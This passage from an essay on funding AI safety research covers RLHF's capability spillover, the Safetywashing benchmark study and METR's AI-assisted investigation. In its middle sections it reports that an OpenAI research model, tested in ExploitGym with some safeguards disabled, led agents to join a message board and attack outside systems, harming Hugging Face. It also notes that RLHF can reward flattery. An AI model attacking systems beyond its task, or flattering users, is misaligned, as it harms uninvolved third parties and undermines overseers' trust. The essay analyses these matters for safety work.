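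Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of learning from human feedback in 2017. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons of its behavior, which took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and Coefficient had recommended a $30 million grant to it that year. Because the grant was for general support, nobody can say how much of it funded this research.

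In 2022, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF that had 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The RLHF models were also more truthful and somewhat less toxic. Later that year OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, whose success brought a lot of money and competition into the industry.

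Critics can reasonably call RLHF a capability spillover. A language model that ignores instructions is hard to sell, so a method that makes models follow instructions also gives companies a reason to build bigger ones. If ChatGPT's success brought dangerous systems closer by a year, safety researchers have one less year to prepare. RLHF also rewards answers that people like, which sometimes include flattery and confident mistakes.

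Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended research on the method in a 2023 essay. He argued that researchers needed to solve the simple version of the problem before they could study harder ones, such as how to judge work that people can't evaluate themselves. He was also unpersuaded by arguments that the research had done more harm than good. But he warned against treating every improvement in RLHF as progress on alignment.

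Which side is right depends largely on how soon companies would have found the method without safety researchers. If they would have found it within a few months, because they badly needed useful chatbots, the early research did little to speed up the industry or to make chatbots safer. So a funder can't claim all the credit for safer chatbots and also argue that the commercial boom would have happened anyway.

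#### Safety scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested whether more capable models automatically do better on safety benchmarks. If they do, a company could present ordinary progress as a safety achievement, and a funder could pay for improvements that would have happened anyway.

The researchers collected the scores of dozens of language models on common tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, so a statistical technique called principal component analysis can combine the scores into a single measure of general capability. Ren and colleagues then compared how models ranked on this measure with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. If no models tie, the usual formula for such a rank correlation is

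ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the order is identical, and −1 means it is reversed. With five models, if the two most capable swap places on the safety benchmark and the rest stay where they are, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

Scores on many safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. These included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, several tests of moral knowledge, and popular measures of how much people like a chatbot's answers, which developers often treat as measures of alignment. Scores on tests of bias and of resistance to misuse were much less closely correlated with capability. More capable models scored worse for safety on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they knew more. Ren and colleagues recommended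 that safety researchers concentrate on goals they can measure separately from capability.

Checking whether safety scores correlate with general capability is a good way to find benchmarks that add little information, but it doesn't measure spillovers directly. Two scores can rise together across models even if working on one doesn't raise the other. A property can matter for safety even if it improves with capability. For example, a chatbot that gives the right dose of a medicine is safer than one that gets it wrong, whatever the reason. The correlation is most useful for judging whether funding supports work that wouldn't happen otherwise, because developers already have a strong incentive to improve anything that comes with general capability.

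The Hugging Face incident offers some later evidence that a more capable model doesn't always behave better. OpenAI had trained the research model that led the attack to be especially persistent, which is useful in long tasks. In the ExploitGym tests, an agent's chance of joining the message board or the attack could rise with the difficulty of its exercise and the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed it. The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, yet it accounted for 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts in METR's broader set. Those figures aren't rates, because they don't include how many agents OpenAI had started with each model.

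OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during these exercises. If independent researchers confirmed this preliminary result, it would be an example of a safeguard that works without making the model itself more capable, and would meet Ren and colleagues' standard better than a higher score on TruthfulQA would.

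Safety tests can also cause harm directly. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out what safeguards its models needed, and it turned off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. The test harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in it. A funder that pays for similar work should also pay for a secure place to do it, even if this means fewer tests.

### What a grant buys when AI does much of the work

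Three people could not have completed the METR investigation in six days without AI, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search for patterns and pick out passages for them to check. OpenAI eventually let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute, and they used about $400,000 worth of free credits.

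At a salary of $300,000 a year each, six days of work by three people would cost around $22,000. The computing was worth perhaps 18 times as much as the researchers' time on site, though they did other work before and after. The computing would also have used most of an average second-round grant from the AI Safety Fund. As AI does more of the research, a grant that mainly covers salaries will pay for a smaller part of such a project, and researchers may depend more on free credits from the companies they investigate.

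People still need to check AI's work. METR's agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings. The investigators sometimes took a while to notice the agents' mistakes and expect they missed others. They checked what they could by hand but had to trust the agents for much of the rest.

Suppose a typical project costs $60,000 for experiments and $40,000 for people to check and interpret them. A $1 million grant then pays for ten projects. If AI cuts the cost of the experiments by 90%, each project costs $46,000 and the same grant pays for nearly 22. But if the results also become so long and confusing that checking them costs twice as much, each project costs $86,000 and the grant pays for fewer than 12. Much of the gain then depends on finding cheaper ways to check results.

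More findings also won't reduce harm if nobody has time to use them. If a developer's safety team can properly test and adopt only three new methods a year, it gains little from receiving 22 instead of ten, unless some of the extra methods are better. When developers are short of time, the funder might do more good by paying engineers to turn the best method into software that developers can easily install.

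Automation also creates a new independence problem. METR analysed the incident using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in it, with credits from the company that built the model. The investigators acknowledge that the analysis agents' biases probably affected the investigators' own impressions. There is no sign that the model covered anything up, but a funder could reduce the doubt by paying for a second analysis with another company's model and having people compare the passages where the two analyses disagree.
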